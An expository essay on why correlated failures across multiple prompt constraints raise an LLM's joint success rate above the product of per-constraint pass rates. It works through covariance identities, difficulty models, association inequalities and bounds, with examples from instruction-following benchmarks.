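# Why correlated constraint failures raise the share of prompts that pass every constraint, and what this means for reliability

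## What does multiplying pass rates predict, and where does the confusion come from?

Many requests to a large language model, known as prompts, set several requirements at once, such as a word limit, a layout and a list of terms to include. Developers who build applications on these models usually need responses that meet all of the requirements. They can count how often that happens, or estimate it by multiplying the pass rates of the individual requirements. The two results agree if failures on one requirement are unrelated to failures on another. If failures tend to occur on the same prompts, the counted rate is usually higher than the multiplied estimate, and responses that fail tend to miss several requirements at once.

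### The basic quantities

A *constraint* is one requirement on a response that a checker can mark pass or fail. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) gives a sample prompt with four constraints. It asks for a short essay about renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, contains no word longer than eight characters, and includes the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A short program can check each constraint. If a response uses the word "the" once but meets the other three constraints, the prompt as a whole still fails.

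Real failures can be just as narrow. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a poem that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under two constraints. The poem met the first, which required an unquoted explanation after every quoted phrase. The second required each sentence to begin with the last word of the previous one. Two of the three links were correct, but one sentence ended in "sea" and the next began with "Sea-light", so the checking program rejected the response.

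A grid with one row per prompt and one column per constraint can record each pass as 1 and each failure as 0. The *constraint-level pass rate* is the share of ones in the whole grid, and the *joint success rate* is the share of rows that are all ones. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) compute the joint success rate by multiplying the marks within each row, which gives 1 only if the response meets every constraint, and then averaging over the prompts. A *marginal pass rate* is the share of ones in a single column, which is how often responses meet that constraint regardless of the others. Multiplying the marginal pass rates of all k constraints gives the *independence product*, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

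Papers use different names for the joint success rate, and they use "prompt-level accuracy" for two different measures. Harada and colleagues use that term for the joint success rate, which Xu and colleagues call the task-level pass rate and Vasileva calls "strict CSR". Vasileva's "marginal CSR" is a constraint-level pass rate because it averages over the whole grid. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a prompt-level accuracy, but its formula gives the share of constraints that each response meets, which is a constraint-level figure. With ten constraints per prompt and independent failures, a score of 90% on that measure would correspond to a joint success rate of about 35%.

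A constraint's marginal pass rate also depends on which other constraints are in the prompt. Harada and colleagues asked models to write code under up to six style rules. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to the limit on characters per line 99% of the time when that was the only rule, but 20% of the time when there were five others. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 97% and 2%. Multiplying the pass rates measured for each rule alone would greatly overestimate the joint pass rate here, because the line limit was harder to meet alongside other rules, not because of how failures cluster. The independence product should use marginal pass rates from prompts where all the constraints appear together.

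Failures on two constraints are independent if, for example, knowing that a response broke the word limit doesn't change the probability that it also broke the layout rule. If 90% of responses meet the word limit, and 90% of those also meet the layout rule, then 81% meet both. Each further independent constraint with the same pass rate removes another tenth of the remaining responses, so the share that meets every constraint falls to 66% at four constraints and 35% at ten. This happens even when no constraint interferes with another, because multiplying by a number below one always lowers the product. A model that looks dependable on each constraint can therefore fail most prompts with many constraints.

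### One hundred prompts with two constraints

Two constraints are enough to show the problem. Suppose a model answers 100 prompts, each with the same two constraints, and meets each constraint on 90 of them. Ten responses break the first constraint and ten break the second, but these totals don't determine how many responses break both. The table gives three possibilities. Its numbers are calculated for this example and don't describe a real model. The halves appear because the numbers are expected counts.

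| How the failures fall | φ | Prompts with no violation | Prompts with one violation | Prompts with two violations | Violations in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 81 | 18 | 1 | 20 |
| Partly on the same prompts | 0.5 | 85.5 | 9 | 5.5 | 20 |
| Entirely on the same prompts | 1 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The last column is the same in every row. The model always makes 20 mistakes, and the constraint-level pass rate and each marginal pass rate are always 90%. Only the placement of the mistakes differs. Suppose one prompt breaks only the first constraint and another breaks only the second. Moving the first prompt's mistake to the second prompt leaves the first with no violations and the second with two. Nine such moves turn independent failures into complete overlap and raise the number of clean prompts from 81 to 90. With more than two constraints, the argument needs a proper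 proof and some conditions.

The second column, φ (the Greek letter phi), measures how strongly the two outcomes go together. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to marks that can only be pass or fail. At 0 the outcomes are independent, and at 1 the two constraints always pass together or fail together. Below 0, a response that breaks one constraint is less likely than usual to break the other. The formula divides the excess of joint success over the product by a term that depends only on the two marginal pass rates:

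φ = (joint success rate − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

In the middle row, φ is (0.855 − 0.81) / 0.09, or 0.5. When the two pass rates are equal, as they are here, a positive φ shows how far the failures are from independence, as a fraction of the way to complete overlap. The number of prompts with two violations is 1 under independence and 10 under complete overlap, so a φ of 0.5 corresponds to the midpoint, 5.5.

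Vasileva computed φ for 601 pairs of constraints and found an average of 0.067, which would raise the number of clean prompts in the table above from 81 to about 81.6. A few pairs have a much higher φ. For example, one constraint in that benchmark fixes the number of sentences, and another requires the first letters of the sentences to spell a given word, which also fixes their number. A response with the wrong number of sentences fails both, and φ for that pair is 0.501, close to the value in the table's middle row. Vasileva attributes such cases to both constraints depending on the same feature of the text, and finds no sign that they compete.

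### Two ways to misread the result

Correlated failures make backup systems less reliable, which leads many people to wrongly expect that they also make joint success less likely. A hospital with two generators loses power only if both fail, so its engineers care about the column of double failures, which rises from 1 to 10 as the overlap grows. A prompt with two constraints fails if either one is violated, so the column that matters is the one with no violations. Both kinds of system can occur in the same application, because a developer who retries a failed prompt is using a backup. Vasileva therefore separates whether constraints fail together within one response from whether the same prompt fails again on the next attempt.

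The opposite mistake is to conclude that constraints help each other because their joint pass rate exceeds the product of their individual pass rates. Purpura and colleagues make this mistake. They asked seven models to write marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts under as many as 20 constraints, correlated the results for pairs of constraints, and labelled the positively correlated pairs "synergistic". For Mixtral-8x7B, they report a correlation of 0.404 between describing a product's features correctly and backing up every claim, which they take to indicate that asking for factual accuracy also encourages the model to supply evidence.

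Asking for correct features may encourage the model to support its claims, but a positive correlation between the two marks cannot establish this. The marks would also tend to agree if some products were harder to write about than others, or if a few responses were poor throughout. Evidence of encouragement would have to come from comparing how often the model supports its claims when the prompt also asks for correct features with how often it does so when the prompt does not. That comparison shows whether a marginal pass rate changes. The correlation φ does not show this, because it can take any value from 0 to 1 in the table while both marginal pass rates stay at 90%.

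A high correlation between two constraints can add little to the joint pass rate when a model almost always passes each one. The highest correlation that Purpura and colleagues discuss is 0.866, for DeepSeek-R1 8B, between having a clear purpose and using unambiguous language. The model passed these constraints 99.90% and 99.86% of the time. Multiplying the rates gives 99.76%, and the joint pass rate cannot exceed the lower of the two, so this very strong "synergy" could add at most a tenth of a percentage point. The correlation rests on a handful of responses that broke both constraints. The same language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged both constraints, so some of the agreement could come from the judge.

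Vasileva also uses the word "synergy" for the excess of joint success over the product, but is more cautious about what it means. One hypothesis was that models enter a "compliance mode" on easy prompts and concentrate on satisfying every constraint at once. The excess was larger on easy prompts, but Vasileva attributes this to the arithmetic of the product and rejects the behavioural explanation. That rejection is perhaps too quick, since a compliance mode would also produce a larger excess on easy prompts. Vasileva is still right to be cautious about the arithmetic, because the pass rates limit how large the excess can be. With two constraints at 50% each, complete overlap adds 25 percentage points to the product; at 90% it adds 9, and at 99% it adds 1. The excess can therefore differ between two sets of prompts even if the model works the same way on both.

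Xu and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for why joint success rates on their own benchmark exceed the product of the individual pass rates. Some tasks make every constraint in them hard to meet, so failures concentrate in those tasks and more of the others have none. This can happen even if meeting one constraint doesn't make another easier to meet.

With the pass rates held fixed, correlation lowers the number of failing prompts but raises the average number of violations in each, so it is also a mistake to treat a joint pass rate above the product as a sign that a system is safer. In the table, independent failures affect 19 of 100 prompts, with an average of 1.05 violations each. At a φ of 0.5, 14.5 prompts fail with about 1.4 violations each, and under complete overlap, 10 fail with 2 each. A program that rejects any flawed response does better with complete overlap because it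 discards 10 responses instead of 19. An editor who can repair one broken constraint in a minute, but has to start again when both are broken, does better with independent failures because they require one rewrite per hundred prompts instead of ten.

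## Why does clustering raise the share of prompts that pass everything?

If failures on two constraints were independent, the share of prompts that pass both would equal the product of the two pass rates. Clustering raises that share above the product by the covariance of the two outcomes. With more than two constraints, the share of prompts that pass all of them exceeds the product of their pass rates if some prompts are harder than others and a hard prompt is hard for all of its constraints.

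### Two constraints

Let X₁ and X₂ be the marks for the two constraints, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so that the joint success rate is the average of X₁X₂ over all prompts. The *covariance* of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Here the averages are the marginal pass rates p₁ and p₂, which gives

P(both pass) = p₁p₂ + Cov(X₁, X₂)

The excess over the product therefore equals the covariance. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) prove the same identity in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* for two AI agents that must both succeed. The φ coefficient is this covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

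Failures have the same covariance as passes. Covariance is also the average product of the two marks' distances from their own averages. Switching from passes to failures flips the sign of both distances, and the two minus signs cancel. The share of prompts that fail both constraints therefore rises by the same amount as the share that pass both. These extra prompts can only come from those with exactly one violation, whose share falls by twice the covariance:

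P(both fail) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + Cov(X₁, X₂)

P(exactly one fails) = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) − 2 Cov(X₁, X₂)

In the earlier table of 100 prompts, a φ of 0.5 corresponds to a covariance of 4.5 percentage points, which accounts for every difference between the φ = 0.5 row and the independent row.

The same change in percentage points can be a small proportional change in one share and a large one in another. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) studied a system in which a language model classifies network traffic and then identifies the variant of any attack. Each step produces a set of candidate labels and fails if the set omits the true one. The average correlation between failures at the two steps was 0.298. If each step fails 5% of the time, this correlation gives a covariance of about 1.4 percentage points, and both shares change by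 that amount compared with independent failures. The share of inputs with at least one failure drops from 9.75% to 8.3%, a 15% reduction. The share with two failures rises from 0.25% to 1.67%, which is 6.7 times as many, because double failures are so rare when failures are independent.

Correlations can be much stronger than this. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 test missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same language model, the φ between their failures was 0.916. They report a pass rate of 61% for agents that share a model. At that rate, both agents would succeed on 37% of missions if their failures were independent, but with the measured correlation the identity gives about 59%.

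The identity holds whatever causes the covariance, even if it is an accident of how the checks are defined. In an earlier version of Li's system, the second step's label only renamed the first step's label in all 20,958 samples Li checked. The average correlation was 0.78, and it fell to 0.30 when Li gave the second step a task of its own.

For three constraints, we can apply the identity twice, treating "passes constraints 2 and 3" as a single outcome:

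P(all three pass) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁ Cov(X₂, X₃) + Cov(X₁, X₂X₃)

Bhardwaj and colleagues extend this pattern to any number of components. The last term depends on whether responses that pass constraint 1 are more likely than others to pass both of the remaining constraints. Pairwise correlations don't determine this term, so even if every pair is positively correlated, an excess is guaranteed only under some further assumption about why failures cluster.

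### Prompts that differ in difficulty

A simple assumption is that each prompt has its own probability, q, of passing each of its constraints. An easy prompt might have a q of 0.99 and a hard one a q of 0.5. Within a prompt, the constraints pass or fail independently, like tosses of the same biased coin. Across prompts, failures are correlated when we don't know q, because a failure on one constraint suggests that the prompt is hard and therefore more likely to fail its other constraints.

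Let E[·] stand for an average over prompts. Two constraints both pass with probability q² on a given prompt, so their joint success rate is E[q²], while multiplying their separate success rates gives (E[q])². The difference is the variance of q, which measures how widely q varies around its average. It is zero if all prompts are equally hard and positive otherwise. Li derives a more general version for steps that respond differently to the same difficulty, in which the covariance of their outcomes equals the covariance of their pass probabilities as difficulty varies.

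Li also tested whether shared difficulty could explain the correlation in the network-traffic system, by pairing one model's result at the first step with a different model's result at the second step on the same input. This produced about as much correlation as using one model for both steps, so Li attributes the correlation to the inputs. But in Bhardwaj and colleagues' handoff experiment, replacing the second agent's model significantly weakened the link between failures, so some of their clustering came from weaknesses specific to a model. Both input difficulty and model-specific weaknesses can make q vary, because q is the chance that a particular model meets a constraint in a particular prompt.

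If a prompt passes each of its k constraints independently with probability q, it passes all of them with probability qᵏ, so the joint success rate across prompts is E[qᵏ]. Each constraint has a marginal pass rate of E[q], so the independence product is (E[q])ᵏ. Suppose half of all prompts are easy, with a q of 0.9, half are hard, with a q of 0.5, and each has ten constraints. The average q is 0.7, so the independence product is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. But the easy prompts pass everything 34.9% of the time and the hard ones 0.1% of the time, so the actual joint success rate is 17.5%, about six times the product.

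The average is higher because joint success is much more sensitive to q on easy prompts than on hard ones. Raising q from 0.90 to 0.91 on the easy prompts raises their joint success rate by about 4 percentage points. Lowering q from 0.50 to 0.49 on the hard prompts lowers theirs by only about 0.02 points, because they almost never pass all ten constraints. The average q is unchanged, but more prompts pass everything.

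*Jensen's inequality* turns this observation into a general result. It applies to any function whose graph bends upwards, like the side of a cup, and states that the average of the function is at least the function of the average. For qᵏ, the proof takes a few lines. Write m for E[q], and draw the straight line that touches the curve qᵏ at q = m. The height of this line at q is mᵏ + kmᵏ⁻¹(q − m). To show that the curve never drops below the line, factor the difference:

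qᵏ − mᵏ = (q − m)(qᵏ⁻¹ + qᵏ⁻²m + … + mᵏ⁻¹)

The long bracket has k terms. If q is above m, each term is at least mᵏ⁻¹, so the bracket is at least kmᵏ⁻¹. If q is below m, the bracket is at most kmᵏ⁻¹, but it multiplies a negative number, which reverses the inequality. In both cases,

qᵏ ≥ mᵏ + kmᵏ⁻¹(q − m)

Now average both sides over all prompts. The average of q − m is zero, so the last term disappears and leaves

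E[qᵏ] ≥ (E[q])ᵏ

With two or more constraints, the two sides are equal only if q is the same for every prompt. Any variation in difficulty raises joint success above the product.

Real constraints differ in difficulty. For most models, including a given word is easier than hitting an exact word count. The result still holds when each constraint has its own pass probability, as long as no constraint is easier to pass on a harder prompt. If we pick two prompts at random and compare their pass probabilities on constraints 1 and 2, the harder prompt has an equal or lower probability on both. The two differences therefore never have opposite signs, so their product is never negative. The average of that product is twice the covariance, so the covariance can't be negative either. The chance of passing both constraints also never rises as prompts get harder, so we can treat the pair as a single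 constraint and repeat the argument with constraint 3, and so on up to constraint k.

Li proves the inequality under a broader condition, which statisticians call *association*. Failures are associated if any two scores that never decrease when more steps fail have a covariance of zero or more. Two such scores are the total number of failures and an indicator of whether two particular steps both failed. Association rules out the cases in which every pair of constraints is positively correlated but the probability of passing them all is still below the product of the individual pass rates.

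### The even system and the clustered system

A calculation with two invented systems shows how large the effect can be. Each prompt has ten constraints. The *even system* passes each constraint independently with probability 0.95 on every prompt. The *clustered system* passes all ten constraints on 90% of prompts. On the other 10%, it passes each constraint independently with probability 0.5.

Both systems have a constraint-level pass rate of 95%, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. They also make the same number of mistakes. The even system averages 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 violations per prompt, and the clustered system averages five violations on a tenth of its prompts, which is also 0.5 overall. Their joint success rates are far apart:

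Even system: 0.95¹⁰ = 59.9%

Clustered system: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5¹⁰ = 90.0%

Out of 1,000 prompts, the clustered system answers about 300 more than the even system with no violations, although its failing responses break about five constraints on average. In the even system, φ is 0 for every pair of constraints. In the clustered system, q is 0.05 above its average on 90% of prompts and 0.45 below it on the rest, so its variance is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.45² = 0.0225. Dividing this by 0.95 × 0.05 gives a φ of about 0.47 for any two constraints.

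When each constraint passes 95% of the time, the joint success rate can still vary widely. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) gives the limits for a model that must retrieve several associations from its prompt, and the same formulas apply to constraints. Joint success can't exceed the lowest marginal pass rate. It also can't fall below 1 minus the sum of the failure rates, because the share of failing prompts is largest when no two failures fall on the same prompt. For ten such constraints, the limits are 95% and 50%. The clustered system is close to the upper limit. The even system is nearer the lower limit but still above it, because a few of its prompts contain more than one violation.

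Joint success rises above the independence product when failures cluster on particular prompts, but not when they only cluster on particular constraints. A system that always meets nine of its constraints and meets the tenth half the time also has a constraint-level pass rate of 95%, but its joint success rate is only 50%, the same as its independence product. For a given average pass rate, the product is lower when pass rates differ between constraints than when they are equal.

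### Difficulty that varies smoothly

The clustered system has only two kinds of prompt, but in the *beta-binomial model* q can take any value between 0 and 1. The values of q follow a beta distribution with two positive parameters, α and β. The relative frequency of each q is proportional to q^(α−1) × (1 − q)^(β−1), and the average q is α/(α + β). Nearly all prompts have a q close to the average when α and β are both large, and q is more spread out when they are small. Harada and colleagues estimate α and β from part of their data and use the model to predict joint success. The model fits their text prompts better than their coding prompts.

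We can find the joint success rate by adding constraints one at a time. A prompt passes its first constraint with probability α/(α + β) on average. Now keep only the prompts that passed. A prompt with a high q is more likely to be among them, in direct proportion to q, so the frequencies gain an extra factor of q. The result is another beta distribution, with α + 1 in place of α. The average chance of passing the next constraint is therefore (α + 1)/(α + β + 1). Each further pass raises α by one again, and multiplying the chances together gives

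P(all k pass) = α/(α + β) × (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (α + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

The variance of q in this model is p(1 − p)/(α + β + 1), where p is the average q. Dividing by p(1 − p) gives the correlation between any two constraints:

ρ = 1/(α + β + 1)

In this model, all pairs have the same φ, written ρ (rho). The model has pass rate p and correlation ρ when α = p(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1).

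With a pass rate of 95%, a correlation of 0.1 and ten constraints, α + β is 9, α is 8.55 and β is 0.45. The chance of passing the first constraint is 8.55/9, or 95%. After one pass, the chance of passing the next is 9.55/10, or 95.5%, and after nine passes it is 17.55/18, or 97.5%. Multiplying all ten chances gives a joint success rate of 70.0%, which is 10 percentage points above the even system. The next table compares this model with the two invented systems as the number of constraints changes, keeping their probabilities the same.

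| Constraints per prompt | Even system | Beta-binomial model, ρ = 0.1 | Clustered system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 90.3% | 90.7% | 92.5% |
| 5 | 77.4% | 80.9% | 90.3% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 70.0% | 90.0% |
| 20 | 35.8% | 57.5% | 90.0% |

The even system loses 5% of its remaining clean prompts with every added constraint. The beta-binomial model loses a smaller proportion each time, because a growing share of the prompts still clean are easy ones. The clustered system hardly declines after five constraints, because nearly all of its hard prompts have failed by then and the easy ones never fail.

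The pass rate and the correlation between pairs don't determine joint success for more than two constraints, even when difficulty explains all of the clustering. A beta-binomial model with the clustered system's pass rate and its φ of 0.47 has the same joint success rate for two constraints, 92.5%. With ten constraints, the model's rate is 85.6%, while the clustered system's is 90.0%. In the clustered system, 90% of prompts have a q of exactly 1, so they never fail however many constraints are added. The beta-binomial model has many prompts with a q slightly below 1, and each extra constraint makes some of them fail.

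### Small correlations and many constraints

The same weak correlation can raise joint success by a much larger factor with eight constraints than with two. Vasileva reports a constraint-level pass rate of 40.7% on prompts with eight constraints, and an average φ of 0.067 across pairs. With two constraints at that pass rate, a correlation of 0.067 raises joint success from 16.6% to 18.2%, or by about a tenth. With eight, joint success would be 0.407⁸, or 0.075%, under independence, while the beta-binomial model gives about 0.48%, more than six times as much.

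The effect grows so quickly because the number of pairs of constraints grows quickly, from one pair with two constraints to 28 with eight. If we write q as its average plus a deviation and expand qᵏ, each pair contributes the same proportional increase, which here is a little under 10%. The 28 pairs alone would bring joint success to about 3.7 times the product. The remaining terms, which involve three or more constraints at a time, bring it to 6.4 times.

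The proportional increase from each pair is ρ(1 − p)/p, so it is largest when the pass rate is low. The gain in percentage points can still be very small. Going from 0.075% to 0.48% adds about four clean prompts per thousand. In the example with ten constraints and a 95% pass rate, a correlation of 0.1 adds about 100 per thousand, which matters far more to a developer deciding whether to use a system.

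Vasileva describes the failures as "nearly independent" and treats joint success as approximately the product of the pass rates. This is reasonable for a typical pair of constraints but badly wrong for eight. The measured joint success rate was 5.7%, about 76 times the product and 12 times the beta-binomial figure. Much of the remaining gap could come from combining 15 models of very different ability. Vasileva computed φ separately for each model and then took the median, which leaves out differences between models, but the 5.7% includes them. Over the whole benchmark, constraint-level pass rates ranged from 15.5% for Kimi K2.6 to 79.8% for GPT-5.5. Combining strong and weak models has the same effect as combining easy and hard prompts. A model that passed each constraint 80% of the time, independently, would pass all eight on 16.8% of prompts. One such model among 15 would contribute 1.1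 percentage points to the combined rate even if the other 14 never passed all eight.

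## When does positive correlation not raise joint success?

With two constraints, any positive correlation between the outcomes raises joint success above the product of the individual pass rates, which is what independence would give. With three or more, joint success can be below that product even when every pair is positively correlated. Joint success is certain to exceed the product only under a stronger condition, such as a difficulty that makes every constraint harder at once.

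### Three constraints that each fail half the time

Suppose a model breaks each of three constraints on half of its prompts. If the failures were independent, it would meet all three on 0.5³, or 12.5%, of prompts. The table compares independence with an invented pattern of failures that has the same pass rate for each constraint.

| Constraints broken | Share of prompts in the invented pattern | Share if failures were independent |
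|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 12.5% |
| Exactly one | 54% (18% for each constraint) | 37.5% |
| Exactly two | 18% (6% for each pair) | 37.5% |
| All three | 20% | 12.5% |

Each of the three constraints fails on 50% of prompts: 20% where both others also fail, 12% where exactly one other fails, and 18% where it fails alone. Each pair fails together on 26% of prompts, made up of the 20% where all three fail and 6% where only that pair does. If failures were independent, this figure would be 25%, so every pair has a small positive correlation (φ = 0.04). Yet only 8% of prompts pass all three constraints, compared with 12.5% under independence.

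Joint success falls because each constraint is less likely to pass when the other two both pass. Constraints 2 and 3 both pass on 26% of prompts, but only 31% of those prompts also pass constraint 1, compared with 50% of all prompts. In the identity for three constraints, the covariance between passing constraint 1 and passing both of the others is therefore 8% − 0.5 × 26%, or −5 percentage points. The positive covariance between constraints 2 and 3 adds only 0.5 points to the 12.5% expected under independence, so joint success is 12.5 + 0.5 − 5 = 8%.

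A model could produce this pattern if it failed every constraint on one prompt in five and the constraints competed on the rest. On the other 80% of prompts, it meets each constraint 62.5% of the time but meets all three only 10% of the time, compared with 24% if the constraints were independent. The complete failures add just enough positive correlation to outweigh the effect of this competition in every pair.

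Positive correlation between two agents makes them more likely to both succeed than if they were independent. In a longer chain of agents that must all succeed, positive correlation between pairs doesn't guarantee a higher chance of joint success. Bhardwaj and colleagues overlook this when they conclude that "dependence only helps" such a chain. Their formula shows that dependence doesn't lower the chance of joint success if each agent's success has a non-negative covariance with the joint success of all the agents after it.

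The joint success rate can be zero even when every pair of constraints is independent. *Two Concepts of Positive Dependence* (Ahmed, Langberg and colleagues, 1978) gives an example with eight equally likely outcomes, which we can treat as prompts. Constraint 1 passes on prompts 1 to 4, constraint 2 on prompts 1, 2, 5 and 6, and constraint 3 on prompts 3 to 6. Each pair of constraints passes together on two of the eight prompts, as expected under independence, but no prompt passes all three.

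Stronger correlation between pairs does rule out a shortfall. Let p be the pass rate of each of three constraints and q the share of prompts that pass any given pair. A response that passes constraint 1 can only fail overall by breaking constraint 2 or constraint 3, and each of these happens on p − q of prompts. Joint success is therefore at least p − 2(p − q). Writing q in terms of φ shows that this is at least p³ whenever

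φ ≥ (1 − p)/2

For constraints that pass half the time, φ must reach 0.25, far above the 0.04 in the table. At a 95% pass rate, 0.025 is enough. An example from Bhardwaj and colleagues is well above the threshold. Three components each succeed 60% of the time and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time, which gives a φ of 0.44. With these figures, all three could succeed together between 33.0% and 46.5% of the time, which is above the 21.6% expected if they were independent.

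### Shared difficulty

If no constraint is easier to pass on a harder prompt, and constraints pass or fail independently within a prompt, joint success can't be below the product of the individual pass rates. The earlier proof's comparison of two random prompts also proves that if two quantities both rise, or both fall, as a third rises, their covariance is never negative. *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (Esary, Proschan and Walkup, 1966) credits this inequality to Chebyshev.

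Difficulty often has several sources, such as the length of a prompt and the obscurity of its topic. Harris's inequality applies when these sources are independent of each other. *A lower bound for the critical probability in a certain percolation process* (Harris, 1960) studied a maze on a square grid in which each link is active or passive independently of the others. The lecture notes *Correlation Inequalities* prove the general inequality one factor at a time. Among prompts of a given length, Chebyshev's inequality shows that the rate of passing both of two constraints is at least the product of their separate pass rates. Those pass rates both fall or stay the same as prompts get longer, so applying Chebyshev's inequality again across lengths proves the same bound for all prompts.

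The sources of difficulty need to be independent, or at least not negatively correlated. Suppose constraint 1 gets harder only as prompts get longer, and constraint 2 only as topics get more obscure. If long prompts tend to have familiar topics, prompts that are hard for constraint 1 tend to be easy for constraint 2. The two outcomes are then negatively correlated, even though neither longer prompts nor more obscure topics make either constraint easier.

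### Association and orthant dependence

Esary and colleagues at Boeing wanted a lower bound on the reliability of systems with many parts, including repairable ones, without requiring the parts to fail independently. Their condition, *association*, became standard after they published it in *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967). Association requires that two scores never have a negative covariance if neither ever falls when a failed constraint changes to a pass, as in Li's version for failures. It is enough to check scores that only take the values 0 and 1.

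The result for joint success follows in two steps. Let one score be 1 if a response passes constraint 1, and let the other be 1 if it passes all the remaining constraints. Neither score falls when another constraint passes, so under association their covariance is at least zero, and

P(all k pass) ≥ p₁ × P(constraints 2 to k pass)

Repeating the argument for each remaining constraint gives the full product. The outcomes of two constraints are associated exactly when their correlation is non-negative. In the three-constraint example, this pair of scores has a covariance of −5 points, so the outcomes are not associated.

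Esary and colleagues also prove two rules that make association easier to establish. Independent quantities are associated, and so are functions of associated quantities that never fall when those quantities rise. Suppose whether a response passes a constraint depends on how easy the prompt is and on a random draw that is independent for each constraint. If an easier prompt or a more favorable draw never turns a pass into a failure, the outcomes are associated, so shared difficulty is a special case of association.

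*Positive orthant dependence*, a weaker condition that association implies, comes closer to assuming the conclusion. An orthant is the region where several quantities all exceed their chosen thresholds. Ahmed and colleagues call quantities positively orthant dependent if the probability of landing in any such region is at least the product of the separate probabilities of exceeding each threshold. For constraints, this means that the probability of passing every constraint in any subset, including the full set, is at least the product of their separate pass probabilities.

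Ahmed and colleagues note that other statisticians define orthant dependence by how often all the quantities fall at or below their thresholds. For constraints, that version concerns how often they all fail. The two versions are equivalent for two constraints but not for three. The invented pattern above satisfies the version about failures, since each pair fails together on 26% of prompts and all three fail on 20%, compared with the 25% and 12.5% that independence predicts. A developer who checked only how often failures coincide could wrongly conclude that the joint success rate must be above the product of the individual success rates.

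Orthant dependence is still useful for extending the result about shared difficulty. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the constraints don't have to be independent among prompts of equal difficulty, as long as they are positively orthant dependent at each level of difficulty and greater difficulty never makes any of them easier. The extended result covers pairs such as the sentence-count and first-letter rules in Vasileva's benchmark, which can fail together even on prompts of the same difficulty.

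Shared difficulty is the most practical of these conditions for a developer to investigate. The developer can sort prompts by a feature such as length and plot each constraint's pass rate against it. If some pass rates rise while others fall, shared difficulty can't justify expecting the joint pass rate to exceed the product of the individual pass rates.

### When joint success falls below the product

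In the earlier example with ten constraints, half the prompts were easy, with a pass probability of 0.9 on every constraint, and half were hard, with a probability of 0.5. Joint success was 17.5%, while the product of the ten pass rates was 2.8%. Suppose instead that five of the constraints are easy on the first half of the prompts and hard on the second half, and the other five are the reverse. Each constraint still passes 70% of the time, so the product is still 2.8%. But every prompt now has five easy constraints and five hard ones, so joint success is 0.9⁵ × 0.5⁵, or 1.8%.

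In this example, φ is 0.19 for two constraints in the same group and −0.19 for two in different groups. The average over all 45 pairs is about −0.02, so the constraints could easily be mistaken for independent, even though joint success is about a third lower than the product of the individual pass rates.

A feature of the response can also affect two constraints in opposite ways. A longer response has more room for required terms but is more likely to exceed a word limit. *Correlation Inequalities* gives a mathematical parallel in networks whose links appear at random. Extra links make the network more likely to be connected but less likely to be drawable without crossing lines. By Harris's inequality, the probability of having both properties is at most the product of their separate probabilities.

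The effect is strongest when a response only has room to satisfy some of its constraints. Suppose a summary must mention three points, but the model only has room for two and picks them at random. Each point appears in two thirds of the summaries, so the independence product is 29.6%, but no summary mentions all three. This is a form of sampling without replacement, and Joag-Dev and Proschan's *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications* includes it among the applications of *negative association*. Negative association means that if two scores depend on separate sets of constraints, and neither score falls when more constraints pass, their covariance can't be positive. The two-step argument for association then works with the inequality reversed, so joint success is at most the independence product.

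Competition between constraints can also reduce joint success without any negative correlation. If competition only lowers the individual pass rates, as with the line limit in Harada and colleagues' coding tests, the product of those rates (the joint success expected under independence) already includes the loss. For two constraints, joint success is below this product only if responses that meet one are less likely than average to meet the other.

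### Limits that need no assumption

The upper and lower limits given earlier for ten constraints apply even if we know nothing about how failures are related. For k constraints whose marginal pass rates add up to Σp, they are

max(0, Σp − (k − 1)) ≤ joint success rate ≤ smallest p

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, and Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that joint success can reach each one. It reaches the upper bound when every failing prompt breaks the hardest constraint. The table gives the bounds for ten constraints with equal pass rates.

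| Pass rate of each constraint | Lowest possible joint success | Independence product | Highest possible joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 34.9% | 90% |
| 95% | 50% | 59.9% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |

At high pass rates, the product of the pass rates is close to the lower bound on joint success. With ten constraints at 99%, negative correlation can lower joint success by at most 0.4 percentage points from that product, while positive correlation can raise it by up to 8.6. At 95%, the largest possible loss is about 10 points. It occurs when no prompt fails more than one constraint, which corresponds to a φ of only −0.05 for every pair.

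The lower bound is zero whenever the average pass rate for k constraints is at or below 1 − 1/k, which is 90% for ten constraints. Bhardwaj and colleagues get a higher lower bound by measuring how often groups of components succeed together. For a chain of four agents, the individual and pairwise success rates implied a joint success rate of at least 24.6%. Adding the success rates of groups of three raised this minimum to 41.2% and narrowed the range of possible values by 85.7%.

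*In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* uses the same bounds to explain why testing one item at a time can't show that a model will recall everything it needs. In each trial, the prompt assigned a task to each of several entities, and the model had to recall the task of one entity chosen at random. This measures average recall over the entities, but not how often the model could recall every assignment from the same prompt, because errors scattered across many prompts can give the same average as errors concentrated in a few.

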